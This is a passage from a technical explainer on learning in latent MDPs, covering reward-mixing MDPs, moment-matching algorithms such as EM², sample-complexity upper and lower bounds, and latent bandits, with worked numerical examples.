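For this to work at every state, the learner must know in advance an exploration policy that, in every task, reaches each state at the second-to-last step with probability at least α_2. It must also match cluster labels across states, since the clusters at each state come in an arbitrary order. The first cluster at one state may belong to the same task as the third at another.

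The learner resolves this by using consecutive states. If an episode passes from s to a different state s′, both of its predictions come from the same task, so the learner can link the corresponding clusters. To link all the states, transitions that some action produces with probability at least α_3 must connect them in every task, directly or through other states. This holds with α_3 of at least 1/D if the learner can travel between any two states in an expected D steps. If the links are inconsistent, the algorithm reports failure.

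The sorting and matching take on the order of MA log(MS)/(α_2α_3) long episodes, which also provide estimates of the first-state probabilities. The whole procedure gives a good enough starting model with probability at least 2/3. The learner can raise this probability to 1 − η by repeating the procedure on the order of log(1/η) times and taking a majority vote.

This initialisation preserves the square-root rate. An explore-then-commit learner has regret of order K^(2/3) because it needs a more accurate model when it plans to play for longer. Here the accuracy required of the starting model depends on δ and S but not on K, so the number of initial episodes grows only logarithmically with K. L-UCRL then keeps learning while it earns reward. Under the rank, reachability and connection conditions, and with long enough episodes, the combined method therefore has square-root regret from a cold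 start, plus a large amount of regret from the initial episodes.

### What happened in simulations

Kwon and colleagues also ran L-UCRL with inferred labels in their experiment with M = 7, S = 15, A = 3 and H = 30, where most state-action pairs gave no reward. With a good starting model, it did as well as with true labels. From poor random starting points, EM converged to a local optimum, which produced a wrong model and a worse policy. The success from good starting points suggests that condition 4 is very conservative, since it appears to require far more than 30 steps.

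A second experiment kept the good start and varied the separation δ and the episode length. When δ was small or episodes were short, the estimated probabilities converged slowly to the true ones, but the policy still improved steadily at every setting. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because a good policy only needs a model that predicts whole episodes accurately.

The last experiment tested the initialisation itself on smaller problems with S = 7, A = 2 and M = 3, whose tasks differed only in their transitions. The learner played a million four-step episodes to build the PSR, using histories and tests of length 1, and then 5,000 episodes of 20, 40 or 80 steps for the clustering. The four-step episodes averaged about 95,000 steps for each combination of task, state and action.

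The method found a good starting model when the tasks were far enough apart, but failed when δ was below 0.2. As tasks become more similar, the belief at the end of an episode becomes less certain and the third singular value of the table shrinks. Longer episodes can reduce the uncertainty, but only more data can make up for the smaller singular value, which caused more of the failures. Even in this small environment, a million episodes were too few to build a usable PSR for similar tasks.

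### How much the condition rules out

Two tasks that agree at a single state-action pair violate δ-strong separation, however much they differ elsewhere. A shared final state, such as the end of a game, violates it if nothing more happens there in any task. A maze where only the position of the goal changes also violates it, because the tasks are identical away from the goals. The condition might hold for a robot that can't sense the weather if rain affected every movement, but one covered street would violate it. Kausik and colleagues need only one frequently visited pair at which two tasks differ, although their learner doesn't have to choose the policy that collects the data.

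Kwon and colleagues note that their regret proof also works under a weaker condition: under every policy, a whole episode is very likely to be much more probable in its true task than in any other. Tasks may then agree at some pairs, as long as no policy can avoid the informative ones for most of an episode. A maze with a moving goal still fails this condition, since a player can wander without coming near any goal.

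At least in general POMDPs, the rank conditions cannot replace the requirement that every policy produce evidence about the hidden state. In *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) study a similar condition, under which sequences of several observations distinguish the hidden states. They construct problems that satisfy it but in which regret must grow at least as fast as K^(2/3) if its other factors stay polynomial. Only some action sequences in these problems are informative, so the learner must give up reward to gather information. Strong separation removes this conflict in latent MDPs because it makes every action informative.

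In 2021, Kwon and colleagues did not know whether separation alone, without a starting model or rank conditions, was enough for efficient learning. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proved that it is, given long enough episodes, but their guarantee covers only the final policy. Their algorithm plays an exploratory version of each policy it selects, and the proof does not bound the reward lost in those episodes. Running the algorithm first and then committing to the policy it returns gives regret of order K^(2/3). There appears to be no published proof that strong separation alone is enough for square-root regret.

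## 2021: Two tasks that differ only in their rewards

Strong separation fails in a maze whose goal moves between episodes, but the tasks share all their transitions because the walls stay in place. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, proved that when two equally likely tasks share their transitions, a learner can find a policy within ε of the best in a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε. The learner does not need labels, separation, long episodes or a starting model.

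A reward-mixing MDP is a latent MDP whose tasks have the same transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) and first-state distribution, and differ only in their reward probabilities. An example is a website where different types of user respond differently to the same pages. In the main result, rewards are 0 or 1. Here x denotes a state-action pair, and p_m(x) is the probability that x gives a reward of 1 in task m.

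### What shared transitions make easier

The task has no effect on where an action leads, so the learner can estimate T from all its episodes together, as in an ordinary MDP. Only the rewards, and not the next state, change its belief about the task.

Sharing T across the two tasks also helps the learner measure how rewards are related. To estimate how often two state-action pairs both give a reward in the same episode, the learner can use its estimate of T to find a policy that is likely to reach both. If that policy ignores the rewards along the way, the two tasks are still equally likely among the episodes that reach both pairs.

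The method fails when the tasks' transitions differ. If a policy reaches some room 90% of the time in task 1 and 10% of the time in task 2, nine tenths of the rewards it collects there come from task 1. Another policy might reach the room equally often in both. Different policies therefore mix the tasks in different proportions, which the learner doesn't know. In *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason why the method doesn't extend to general latent MDPs.

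### From correlations to reward probabilities

Averaging the rewards at x over many episodes gives p₊(x) = ½(p₁(x) + p₂(x)). To recover the two tasks, the learner also needs half the difference between them, q(x) = ½(p₁(x) − p₂(x)). It can't learn q from a single reward per episode, because the distribution of that reward depends only on p₊.

Two rewards from the same episode can. The second-order moment of x and y is the probability that both pay 1 when the learner visits both:

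μ(x,y) = ½(p₁(x)p₁(y) + p₂(x)p₂(y)).

Substituting p₁ = p₊ + q and p₂ = p₊ − q makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

μ(x,y) = p₊(x)p₊(y) + q(x)q(y).

The covariance of the two rewards, B(x,y) = μ(x,y) − p₊(x)p₊(y), is therefore q(x)q(y). Arranged in a matrix with one row and one column for each state-action pair, the covariances satisfy

B = qqᵀ.

This matrix has rank 1, and its leading eigenvector gives q up to a common sign.

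In the two-action example from the first section, the reward probabilities in the two tasks are 0.9 and 0.1 for action a and 0.2 and 0.8 for action b, so both averages are 0.5. The joint moment of a and b is ½(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.13, so their covariance is 0.13 − 0.25 = −0.12. The same calculation for two plays of a, and for two plays of b, completes the matrix:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.16 | −0.12 |
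| b | −0.12 | 0.09 |

Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.25, with eigenvector (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the eigenvector by √0.25 gives q = (0.4, −0.3). Adding q to the averages gives the probabilities in task 1, 0.9 and 0.2, and subtracting it gives the probabilities in task 2, 0.1 and 0.8. Using q = (−0.4, 0.3) instead only swaps the names of the tasks, which makes no difference when they are equally likely.

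### When the data cannot determine the model

This calculation needs every entry of B. A latent bandit has only one state, so the learner can play any two actions in the same episode. Kwon and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on bandits that there is therefore no problem of exploring states. In an environment with more states, some entries may be impossible to measure. If a junction leads to a left room or a right room and there is no way back, no episode contains a reward from both. Even a diagonal entry B(x,x) requires two visits to x in one episode, which is impossible if the environment never returns to an earlier state.

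For example, suppose action a is available only at the first step of a two-step episode and b only at the second. The learner can then measure B(a,b) = −0.12 but neither diagonal entry. The true q = (0.4, −0.3) fits this measurement, but so do (0.3, −0.4) and (0.48, −0.25). No amount of data can determine which is correct, so the model is unidentifiable.

In an ordinary MDP, a state that the learner can't reach is harmless because no policy can use it. A similar argument works here. Take an episode that visits x₁, …, x_H and produces a particular sequence of rewards. Let c_t be the average probability, over the two tasks, of the reward at step t. Let d_t be q(x_t) if that reward was 1 and −q(x_t) if it was 0. Given the state-action pairs visited, the probability of the whole reward sequence is

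½[(c₁ + d₁)···(c_H + d_H) + (c₁ − d₁)···(c_H − d_H)].

When we multiply this out, every term with an odd number of d's cancels. We can group the d's in each remaining term into pairs, as in d₁d₂d₃d₄ = (d₁d₂)(d₃d₄). Each pair is, up to a known sign, an entry of B for two visits in the same episode.

Therefore, if two models agree on the transitions, the averages and all the covariances that an episode can reveal, they give every episode the same probability under every policy, so any policy that is best in one is best in the other. The three candidates for q above are equally useful for planning. In the environment with two rooms, the learner may never find out whether the task with the higher reward on the left also has the higher reward on the right, but knowing this would not help it choose a better policy.

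### Exploring two state-action pairs at a time

With real data, the learner has to decide which correlations to measure and how accurately. There are up to S²A² combinations of two state-action pairs, and the learner doesn't know in advance which of them it can reach.

Kwon and colleagues reduce this to exploring an ordinary MDP with a larger state, which they call an augmented second-order MDP. The larger state contains the current state, two slots that can each hold a state-action pair, and a count of the filled slots. At each step the learner chooses an action and decides whether to record the current state-action pair in the next free slot. An episode that fills both slots yields one sample for that combination of pairs, which is 1 if both recorded steps gave a reward and 0 otherwise.

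The algorithm explores this process with a reward-free method. Such methods explore an ordinary MDP thoroughly enough to plan for any reward function later. The algorithm replaces real rewards with two bonuses, each capped at 1. Completing a combination with n previous samples gives a bonus of √(ι/n), where ι is a logarithmic factor. Every step also gives a bonus of order √(S/N(s,a)) for uncertainty about the transitions. Before each episode, the learner works backwards through the augmented process to find the policy with the largest total bonus, also capped at 1, and plays that policy. It stops when this total falls below a threshold ε_pe.

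Exploration takes on the order of S²A(H + A)/ε_pe² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The S²A² term comes from the combinations, and the S²AH term comes from the transitions.

### Why rare combinations do little harm

Some combinations will have few samples when exploration stops, but no policy can reach them often. Otherwise, that policy would still have a total bonus above ε_pe, and exploration would have continued. If a combination has n samples and the learner fixes the step at which it records the first half, then every policy completes the combination with probability at most about

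ε_pe √(n/ι).

For a combination with n samples, the error in the estimated correlation is about √(ι/n). The product of this error and the limit on how often a policy can reach the combination is ε_pe, whatever n is. With ε_pe = 0.001 and ι = 1, a combination with 10,000 samples has an error of about 0.01, and a policy may reach it up to 10% of the time. With only 100 samples, the error is about 0.1, but no policy reaches the combination more than 1% of the time.

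An episode contains many combinations, so Kwon and colleagues sort episodes into levels by how many samples their least-sampled combination has. They bound the error in each level and the probability that any policy produces an episode in it. Allowing for every possible first step adds a factor of H. The number of levels grows only logarithmically with H/ε, so summing over them increases the bound only slightly.

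### Fitting a model to uncertain correlations

The learner next looks for reward probabilities that fit all the estimates to within their errors. The unknowns appear in products q(x)q(y), but taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log|q(x)| + log|q(y)| = log|B(x,y)|.

Each measured correlation then puts a linear constraint on the unknown logarithms, and a linear program can find values that satisfy all the constraints. For example, if the estimate of B(a,b) is −0.12 ± 0.02, then log|q(a)| + log|q(b)| must lie between log 0.10 and log 0.14, and q(a) and q(b) must have opposite signs. If the estimate is −0.12 ± 0.15, the true value could be zero, so the learner knows only that |q(a)q(b)| is at most 0.27 and can't tell whether the signs match.

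The program chooses a solution with the smallest sum of logarithms, which favours small differences between the tasks. At a state-action pair where the tasks are identical, every true covariance is zero. With high probability every interval there contains zero, so the program can make the fitted difference negligible.

Choosing the signs is a 2-satisfiability problem, in which each constraint involves two yes-or-no choices, and fast algorithms exist for solving it. Kwon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a slightly altered version of the true model satisfies every constraint, so a solution exists. A planning method such as point-based value iteration then computes a policy for the fitted model. With two tasks, the whole procedure runs in time polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε.

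### From small errors to a good policy

If the correlations were exact, the argument about even numbers of factors would finish the proof. But they are estimated, and the expanded product contains up to 2^(H−1) terms, so the total error could be exponential in H. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by treating episodes differently depending on the number of steps at which the two tasks differ noticeably.

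If there are at least three such steps, the correlations determine the individual differences:

q(x)² = B(x,y) B(x,z) / B(y,z).

Suppose the two-action example had a third action with q = 0.2. The covariances would be −0.12 for a and b, 0.08 for a and the third action, and −0.06 for b and the third action. The formula gives q(a)² = (−0.12 × 0.08)/(−0.06) = 0.16, without needing to play a twice in one episode. Once the fitted reward probabilities are close to the true ones, the error in predicting an episode grows only in proportion to H.

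The state-action pair with the largest difference needs separate treatment. If its q is 0.4 and the other pairs each have a q of 0.02, its error can be 20 times as large as theirs. But its q affects predictions only when multiplied by one of the small q's, which cancels the extra error.

If an episode has at most two noticeable steps, the learner may get the individual values of q badly wrong. The task then affects the episode's probability almost entirely through one correlation, which the fitted model matches by construction.

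### How many episodes it takes

Let q_min be the smallest nonzero |q(x)|. When each step pays at most 1, the number of episodes needed is of order

H⁶ S²A(H + A) / (ε² max(q_min, ε/H²)²),

up to logarithms. The factor q_min appears because the learner has to recover individual differences from products. If q(y) is 0.05, an error of 0.001 in q(x)q(y) becomes an error of 0.02 in q(x). Differences smaller than about ε/H² don't matter, since ignoring them at all H steps changes a policy's value by at most order ε.

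The bound therefore grows like 1/ε² if q_min is a fixed constant. In the worst case it grows like H¹⁰/ε⁴. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) later improved the worst-case bound to 1/ε² times a polynomial in H.

The polynomial in H is large. With S = 15, A = 3, H = 30, q_min = 0.1 and ε = 1 (about 3% of the maximum total reward), the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is more useful for understanding how the difficulty grows with S and A than for estimating how many episodes a learner would need in practice.

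### Why the square of SA is unavoidable

Kwon and colleagues also prove that some problems of this kind require on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes. Their example has two steps, and every episode passes through the same two states. Almost every action pays 1 with probability ½ in both tasks. There are three exceptions, one at the first step and two at the second:

| Action | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
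| c, at step 1 | ½ + √ε | ½ − √ε |
| d, at step 2 | ½ + √ε | ½ − √ε |
| e, at step 2 | ½ − √ε | ½ + √ε |

The best policy plays c, then plays d if it received a reward and e if it did not. This policy earns 1 + 2ε, while any policy that never plays c, or that plays neither d nor e, earns 1.

Every action has an average reward of ½, so individual rewards give no information about which actions are special. Unless the learner plays c and then d or e, the four possible outcomes of the two steps each have probability ¼. Playing c and then d raises the probability of two rewards only to ¼ + ε, which is 0.26 when ε = 0.01. The KL divergence between this distribution and the uniform one is of order ε², so the learner has to play a right combination on the order of 1/ε² times to detect the difference. There are A² combinations to search, so the total is on the order of A²/ε² plays. Replacing the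 states with trees, as Kwon and colleagues did in their general lower bound, increases the number of choices at each step from A to order SA.

The upper and lower bounds therefore agree in their dependence on S and A if A is at least of order H. Their dependence on ε differs even in this example, where q_min is √ε and the upper bound grows like 1/ε³. The general lower bound for latent MDPs, (SA/M)^M/ε², is also of order S²A²/ε² when M = 2, so sharing transitions does not improve that lower bound's dependence on S and A for two tasks. Sharing transitions did make an algorithm possible in 2021, when no comparable method existed for two tasks with different transitions.

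### Unequal weights and regret

If task 1 has weight w instead of ½, the covariance of two rewards is w(1 − w) times the product of the differences p₁ − p₂. The learner can still recover the size of each difference, but reversing all the signs now gives a different model, because it matters whether the more common task pays more or less. Kwon and colleagues suggest settling this with three rewards from one episode. After subtracting what the averages and covariances explain, their joint moment leaves

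w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) × (the product of the three differences),

whose sign gives the answer. This quantity can be very small. With w = 0.6 and differences of 0.2, it is about 0.0004 in size, and detecting it takes on the order of seven million samples. For unknown weights, they suggest trying a grid of values for w and testing the resulting policies. They outline these extensions without proving a bound for them.

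The guarantee covers only the final policy. During exploration, the learner chooses actions to reach new combinations, regardless of reward, so it may lose nearly all the available reward in each of these episodes. Exploring first and then committing to the final policy gives regret of order K^(2/3) when q_min is fixed, and K^(4/5) under the worst-case 1/ε⁴ bound. Kwon and colleagues left to future work an algorithm that minimises regret while it learns.

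## 2022 and 2023: Any number of reward functions

The 2021 method for two tasks relied partly on estimating how much the tasks' reward probabilities differ. With three or more tasks, the data may not determine even part of the reward model. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues removed the need for such estimates. They proved that a learner can find a near-optimal policy in a reward-mixing MDP with any number M of tasks, and that for a fixed M the number of episodes it needs is polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε. The learner must know M but not the tasks' weights.

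### Predicting episodes instead of recovering tasks

Their learner looks for a model that gives nearly the same distribution over whole episodes as the true model, under every policy. The best policy for such a model is close to optimal in the true model, even if the fitted tasks look nothing like the real ones.

This is difficult because it must hold under every policy. For a single fixed policy, a standard statistical method that compares candidate models in pairs finds a good one in a polynomial number of episodes. But the number of history-dependent policies is doubly exponential in H, so the learner can't check them one at a time. It needs a limited set of measurements that determines the distribution of episodes under all policies.

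Moments can serve this purpose. When rewards are 0 or 1, the moment of order q for the state-action pairs x₁, …, x_q is

Σ_m w_m p_m(x₁) ··· p_m(x_q),

the probability that all q visits pay 1. If there are Z possible reward values, each combination of values has its own moment. Because the tasks share their transitions, the probability of an entire episode is a moment of order H multiplied by transition and policy probabilities that don't depend on the task. The learner therefore only has to find out which low-order moments determine the moments of order H.

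### Why order 2M − 1 is enough

The answer comes from work on mixtures of product distributions, which Chen and Moitra (2018) study in *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm*. Such a mixture generates a string of bits by drawing one of M components and then drawing each bit independently, with probabilities that depend on the component. The rewards along a fixed sequence of state-action pairs in a reward-mixing MDP form a mixture of this kind. Each string contains a given bit only once, and an episode may likewise visit a state-action pair only once, so the learner may be unable to measure moments that repeat a pair.

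Suppose that two models with M tasks each agree on all moments up to order 2M − 1. Take any 2M visits x₁, …, x_2M, and number the tasks of both models together from 1 to 2M. Let λ_i be the reward probability at x_i in task i. Then

(p(x₁) − λ₁)(p(x₂) − λ₂) ··· (p(x_2M) − λ_2M) = 0

in every task of both models, because task i makes the i-th factor zero. Multiplying this out expresses p(x₁)···p(x_2M) as a combination of shorter products, with the same coefficients in all 2M tasks. Averaging over the tasks of each model then expresses its moment of order 2M through its lower-order moments, again with the same coefficients. Since the lower-order moments agree, the moments of order 2M agree too. The same step works for every higher order, so the two models give each episode the same probability under any policy.

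If H is less than 2M − 1, no episode contains that many rewards, so moments up to order H are enough. The required order is therefore d = min(2M − 1, H).

Lower orders can be too few. Here are two models of a single action, each with two tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward probabilities and weights | 0.2 (weight ¼), 0.6 (weight ¾) | 0.4 (weight ¾), 0.8 (weight ¼) |
| One play pays | 0.50 | 0.50 |
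| Two plays both pay | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Three plays all pay | 0.164 | 0.176 |

After two rewards, the probability of another is 0.164/0.28 = 0.59 in model A and 0.63 in model B. If the third step also offers an action that gives a reward with probability 0.6 in every task, a player with two rewards should switch to it in model A but not in model B. A learner that has measured only pairs of rewards can't tell whether to switch. Chen and Moitra's construction gives such pairs of models for every M, which agree up to order 2M − 2 and differ at order 2M − 1.

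### From exact moments to estimates

Errors in the estimated moments can grow over an episode. Kwon and colleagues bound this growth by adapting an induction that Chen and Moitra use.

Let p_m be the probability in task m of the reward produced at the first step of an episode, let w_m be the task's weight, and let l be the smallest p_m across the tasks of both models. Writing each p_m as l + (p_m − l) splits the probability of the episode into two parts. In the first part, the factor l is the same for all tasks, so the original models and weights remain, with an episode one step shorter. In the second part, the models have new weights proportional to w_m(p_m − l), so the task with the smallest probability gets a weight of zero and drops out.

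In models A and B, the smallest probability of a reward is 0.2. Model A's new weights are 0 and ¾ × 0.4 = 0.3, so only the task with a reward probability of 0.6 remains. Model B's new weights are ¾ × 0.2 = 0.15 and ¼ × 0.6 = 0.15, so its two tasks become equally likely. The proof now has to compare model A's one task with model B's two, and both models have an average reward of 0.6.

Dropping a task lowers the highest usable order of moments by one, because a moment of order q in the reweighted model depends on moments of orders q and q + 1 in the original. With 2M tasks and moments up to order 2M − 1, the proof can keep dropping tasks until each model has only one, at which point averages are enough.

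The new weights have to be divided by their sum, which may be tiny, and this magnifies the errors. But the same sum multiplies this part of the episode's probability, so the magnification cancels. The result is that if all moments up to order d match to within δ, the ℓ1 distance between the two distributions over episodes is at most

(4HZ)^d δ

under any policy. For two tasks, rewards of 0 or 1 and H = 100, the factor is 800³, or about 5 × 10⁸. Adding up errors over all 2¹⁰⁰ reward sequences separately would give a factor of about 10³⁰.

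### The EM² algorithm

Kwon and colleagues call their algorithm EM², for "Estimate and Match Moments". It is unrelated to expectation-maximisation. It has three stages:

1. Explore to estimate the moments up to order d, along with the transitions. This extends the exploration of pairs from the previous section, with d slots for recording state-action pairs in place of two. The learner can also stop recording early, which gives samples of lower-order moments.
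2. Find a reward-mixing MDP whose moments are all within √(ι/n) of their estimates, where n is the number of samples for that moment and ι is a logarithmic factor. With high probability the true model meets this condition, so a solution exists.
3. Compute the best policy for the fitted model.

EM² needs on the order of (SA)^d episodes, because its bonuses direct it to combinations of d state-action pairs that are both uncertain and reachable. Taking each combination in turn and running the policy most likely to reach it would need on the order of (SA)^(2d), because it wastes episodes on combinations that are hard to reach. For S = 15, A = 3 and two tasks, these numbers are about 91,000 and 8 billion, ignoring the dependence on ε and H.

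After exploration, some moments have much larger errors than others. As in 2021, the proof groups trajectories by the number of samples for their least-sampled combination. Each group's sample threshold is a quarter of the previous group's. Moving from one group to the next doubles the possible error in the moments and halves the limit on how often any policy can produce such a trajectory, so each group contributes about the same amount to the total error.

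The induction works with this grouping because it applies to any set of well-explored trajectories, not just to the set of all trajectories. Its error bound is proportional to the largest probability that any policy assigns to the set.

The second stage appears to be computationally hard. Trying every candidate model may take time exponential in SA. For mixtures of product distributions on n bits, the fastest method Kwon and colleagues know of is Chen and Moitra's, which takes time (n/ε)^(O(M²)). They expect fitting a reward-mixing MDP to be much harder because its moments have unequal errors, but don't prove it. Their guarantee therefore limits the number of episodes but not the computing time, whereas the 2021 method for two balanced tasks also ran in polynomial time.

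### How many episodes it takes

EM² finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

(SA)^d / ε²,

times a polynomial in d, H and Z raised to the power d, and logarithmic factors. With SA = 1,000, the main factor (SA)^d is 10⁹ for two tasks, 10¹⁵ for three and 10²⁷ for five, if episodes are long enough for d to equal 2M − 1. The other factors are enormous as well. The proof sets the exploration threshold at ε/(HL(4H²Z)^d), where L is the number of groups, and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of this threshold. For three tasks, H = 30 and rewards of 0 or 1, (4H²Z)^(2d) alone is about 4 × 10³⁸.

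The dependence on ε is the best possible. The 2021 bound grew like 1/ε⁴ in the worst case, and Kwon and colleagues note that, for two tasks, no method that has to recover the tasks themselves to accuracy ε can improve on 1/ε⁴. Matching only the distribution of episodes avoids this limit. It also lowers the regret of exploring first and then committing from order K^(4/5) in the worst case to K^(2/3).

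For two equally likely tasks, the learner can skip the third-order moments because the lower ones determine them. If p₊(x) is the average reward at x and μ(x,y) is the second-order moment, then the probability that x, y and z all pay is

p₊(x)μ(y,z) + p₊(y)μ(x,z) + p₊(z)μ(x,y) − 2p₊(x)p₊(y)p₊(z).

In the two-action example from the first section, the probability that three plays of action a all give a reward is ½(0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.365, and the formula gives the same value, 3 × 0.5 × 0.41 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.365. The number of episodes needed is then of order (SA)²/ε² times a polynomial in H. This matches the 2021 lower bound of S²A²/ε² in its dependence on S, A and ε. For two tasks with unequal weights, the proven exponent of SA is still 3.

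### When reward probabilities lie on a grid

The order of the moments falls sharply if every reward probability is a multiple of 1/P, for some fixed whole number P. When P = 1, each task's rewards are deterministic, as on a website where each type of visitor either always clicks on a given item or never does.

In the argument for order 2M − 1, each factor p(x_i) − λ_i needed to be zero in only one task. On a grid, the reward probability at x_i has only P + 1 possible values, so many tasks must share one. Choosing λ_i to be the most common value makes the factor zero in at least a fraction 1/(P + 1) of the remaining tasks, so the number of factors needed to cover all 2M tasks is logarithmic in M. With eight tasks per model and deterministic rewards, five factors reduce the two models' 16 tasks to 8, 4, 2, 1 and then 0, so moments up to order 4 are enough, compared with order 15 in the general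 argument.

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound of order (SA)^(2P log M)/ε² on this basis, times a polynomial in H and a factor M^(O(M)). The last factor comes from a different way of controlling errors. The proof inverts a matrix of products of reward probabilities, which could magnify errors without limit if the determinant could be arbitrarily close to zero. But on a grid, a nonzero determinant can't be closer to zero than about M^(−O(M)). The bound therefore still grows faster than exponentially in the number of tasks, but it grows far more slowly with the size of the environment.

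### Hiding a sequence of actions

Kwon and colleagues also prove that some reward-mixing MDPs require at least on the order of (SA)^(c√M)/ε² episodes, for a constant c > 0. In these problems, each step has its own state and one special action. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ in all tasks.

A small version with three steps and four equally likely tasks shows the idea. The table gives the reward probabilities of the special actions:

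| Task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ + δ | ½ + δ | ½ + δ |
| 2 | ½ + δ | ½ − δ | ½ − δ |
| 3 | ½ − δ | ½ + δ | ½ − δ |
| 4 | ½ − δ | ½ − δ | ½ + δ |

In any two columns, each combination of plus and minus appears once. A learner that plays one or two of the special actions in an episode therefore sees rewards that look like independent fair coin flips. The probability of three rewards changes, from ⅛ to ⅛ + δ³, only when the learner plays all three. The best policy plays the first two special actions, and then the third if the first two rewards were equal. The learner can't tell which actions are special until it plays all three in the same episode, so it has to search A³ sequences.

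Extending this pattern to d steps takes 2^(d−1) tasks, which gives an exponent of 1 + log₂ M. With δ = ½, a learner that knows the sequence earns an extra ¼ of a reward per episode however large d is, so the learner has to search for the sequence even if it needs only moderate accuracy. The reward probabilities in this version are all 0, ½ or 1, so an exponent of order log M is unavoidable when the probabilities lie on a grid.

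Kwon and colleagues get √M by using a construction by Chen and Moitra that hides a sequence of d actions with only d² tasks. For ten steps that is 100 tasks, compared with 512 in the pattern above. Each special action's reward probability is ½ plus a deviation. The product of the deviations, averaged over the tasks, must be zero for any set of fewer than d steps but nonzero for all d steps together.

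Chen and Moitra start with d tasks, where task i has the same deviation x_i at each of the first d − 1 steps. For each of these tasks they add d − 1 more, chosen so that the products of their deviations at any q of those steps add up to −x_i^q, which cancels the original task. This makes d + d(d − 1) = d² tasks. They then choose deviations at the last step that correlate with the product of all the earlier deviations, but not with any shorter product.

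This construction's weakness is that the remaining signal may be extremely small. Chen and Moitra guarantee a difference of at least (2d)^(−2d) in the moment of order d, which is about 10⁻²⁶ for ten steps. The lower bound of Kwon and colleagues therefore applies only when ε is below M^(−C√M), for a constant C. For a tolerance such as 1% of the maximum reward, the argument for large M supports an exponent of order log M, not √M.

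Even for tiny ε, the gap between the bounds is wide. With 100 tasks, the upper bound has an exponent of 199 for long episodes, while the construction hides a sequence of only 10 actions. Models A and B show why it is hard to raise the lower bound. They agree up to order 2, but two plays both give a reward with probability 0.28 instead of the 0.25 expected from fair coins, so a learner could find the special actions from pairs of rewards. A hidden sequence has to look like independent coins at every lower order. Chen and Moitra leave open how long such a sequence can be, between order √M and M.

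The lower bound also depends on the learner seeing only the rewards of the actions it takes. If it saw the rewards of all state-action pairs at every step, a number of episodes polynomial in M would be enough.

### One state and many actions

In a latent bandit, which has only one state, a special action can't stay hidden in this way because the learner can play it twice in the same episode. In the four-task example, the probability that both plays are rewarded is ¼ + δ² instead of ¼. In their 2022 paper on latent bandits, Kwon and colleagues show that the number of episodes needed depends only polynomially on A, with an exponent that does not grow with M. This matters for a website with thousands of items to recommend and only a few types of visitor.

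The method measures high-order moments for a small set of actions and infers the rest. Suppose that in every task, action c's reward probability is the average of those of a and b. Any moment involving c is then the average of the corresponding moments for a and b, so the learner can work it out without playing c. With M tasks, each action has a list of M reward probabilities, and at most M of these lists can be linearly independent. The learner finds the relations between them and uses them as follows:

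1. It plays two random actions at the start of each episode and estimates how often each pair of outcomes occurs together. The M leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix give the approximate relations between actions.
2. It chooses a core set of at most 4M log log M + 16 combinations of an action and a reward value. If the estimates for the core set are accurate to within x, those for all other combinations are accurate to within √(2M)·x.
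3. It estimates moments up to order min(2M − 1, H) for the core set only.
4. It fits a model to these moments, extends it to all the actions and computes a policy.

The core set comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements. Estimating each task's coordinates along the eigenvectors directly would be simpler, but the sampling noise could grow with A, because an eigenvector may spread its weight over all the actions. For five tasks, the core set has about 25 members however many actions there are, so there are about 4 × 10¹² combinations of order 9 to measure, compared with 10²⁷ if all of 1,000 actions were used.

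The number of episodes is the sum of two terms. The first is polynomial in A, 1/ε and the other quantities, and pays for learning the relations between actions. The second does not contain A, and depends on the episode length:

- For H ≥ 2M − 1, it is a polynomial in H, Z and M raised to the power 2M − 1, divided by ε^(4M−2).
- For shorter episodes, it is of order H²(2MZ²)^H/ε², up to logarithms. The first term then also depends on 1/w_min, where w_min is the weight of the rarest task.

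The power of ε is so high for long episodes because the proof recovers the tasks. An error of δ in the moments can cause an error of order δ^(1/(2M−1)) in the tasks, so δ must be of order ε^(2M−1), which takes 1/δ² samples. For shorter episodes the proof only matches moments, as EM² does. EM² also works for latent bandits with episodes of any length, and its bound is of order A^d/ε² times factors in H and Z. For three tasks and long episodes, its bound therefore grows like A⁵/ε². The second term of the bandit bound grows like 1/ε¹⁰ but does not depend on A. Kwon and colleagues prove no lower bound for latent bandits, though they conjecture that some exponential dependence on M is unavoidable.

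The experiments used maximum likelihood, approximated with expectation-maximisation (EM), instead of moment matching. The test problems were random latent bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, whose lists of reward probabilities spanned only about four dimensions. One had four tasks, 20 actions and 50,000 episodes of data, and another had seven tasks, 50 actions and 100,000 episodes.

With four tasks, every method that accounted for the hidden task earned more per step as episodes got longer, while an ordinary bandit method did not. With seven tasks, tensor decomposition, a standard way of recovering mixtures from third-order moments, did much worse because it requires the tasks' reward probabilities to be linearly independent. The new method and L-UCRL with EM still performed well. In a test with five tasks, both approached the performance of a policy computed from the true model as the number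 of episodes grew. These results are far better than the worst-case bounds, which for seven tasks involve moments of up to order 13.

Kwon and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If any two tasks differ by at least γ at some action, maximum likelihood needs only polynomially many episodes once the episode length H is on the order of M²/γ², up to logarithmic factors. Clustering each episode by its own estimates would require episodes on the order of A/γ² steps, which is much longer when there are many actions.

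### When the hidden state changes over time

All these methods combine rewards from one episode because they assume that those rewards come from the same task. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Li and Stoltz, 2026) studies a bandit whose hidden state can change after every round, according to a Markov chain. There are no episodes, but before each action the learner sees a context, such as economic data, whose distribution depends on the hidden state. The reward depends on the context, the action and the hidden state.

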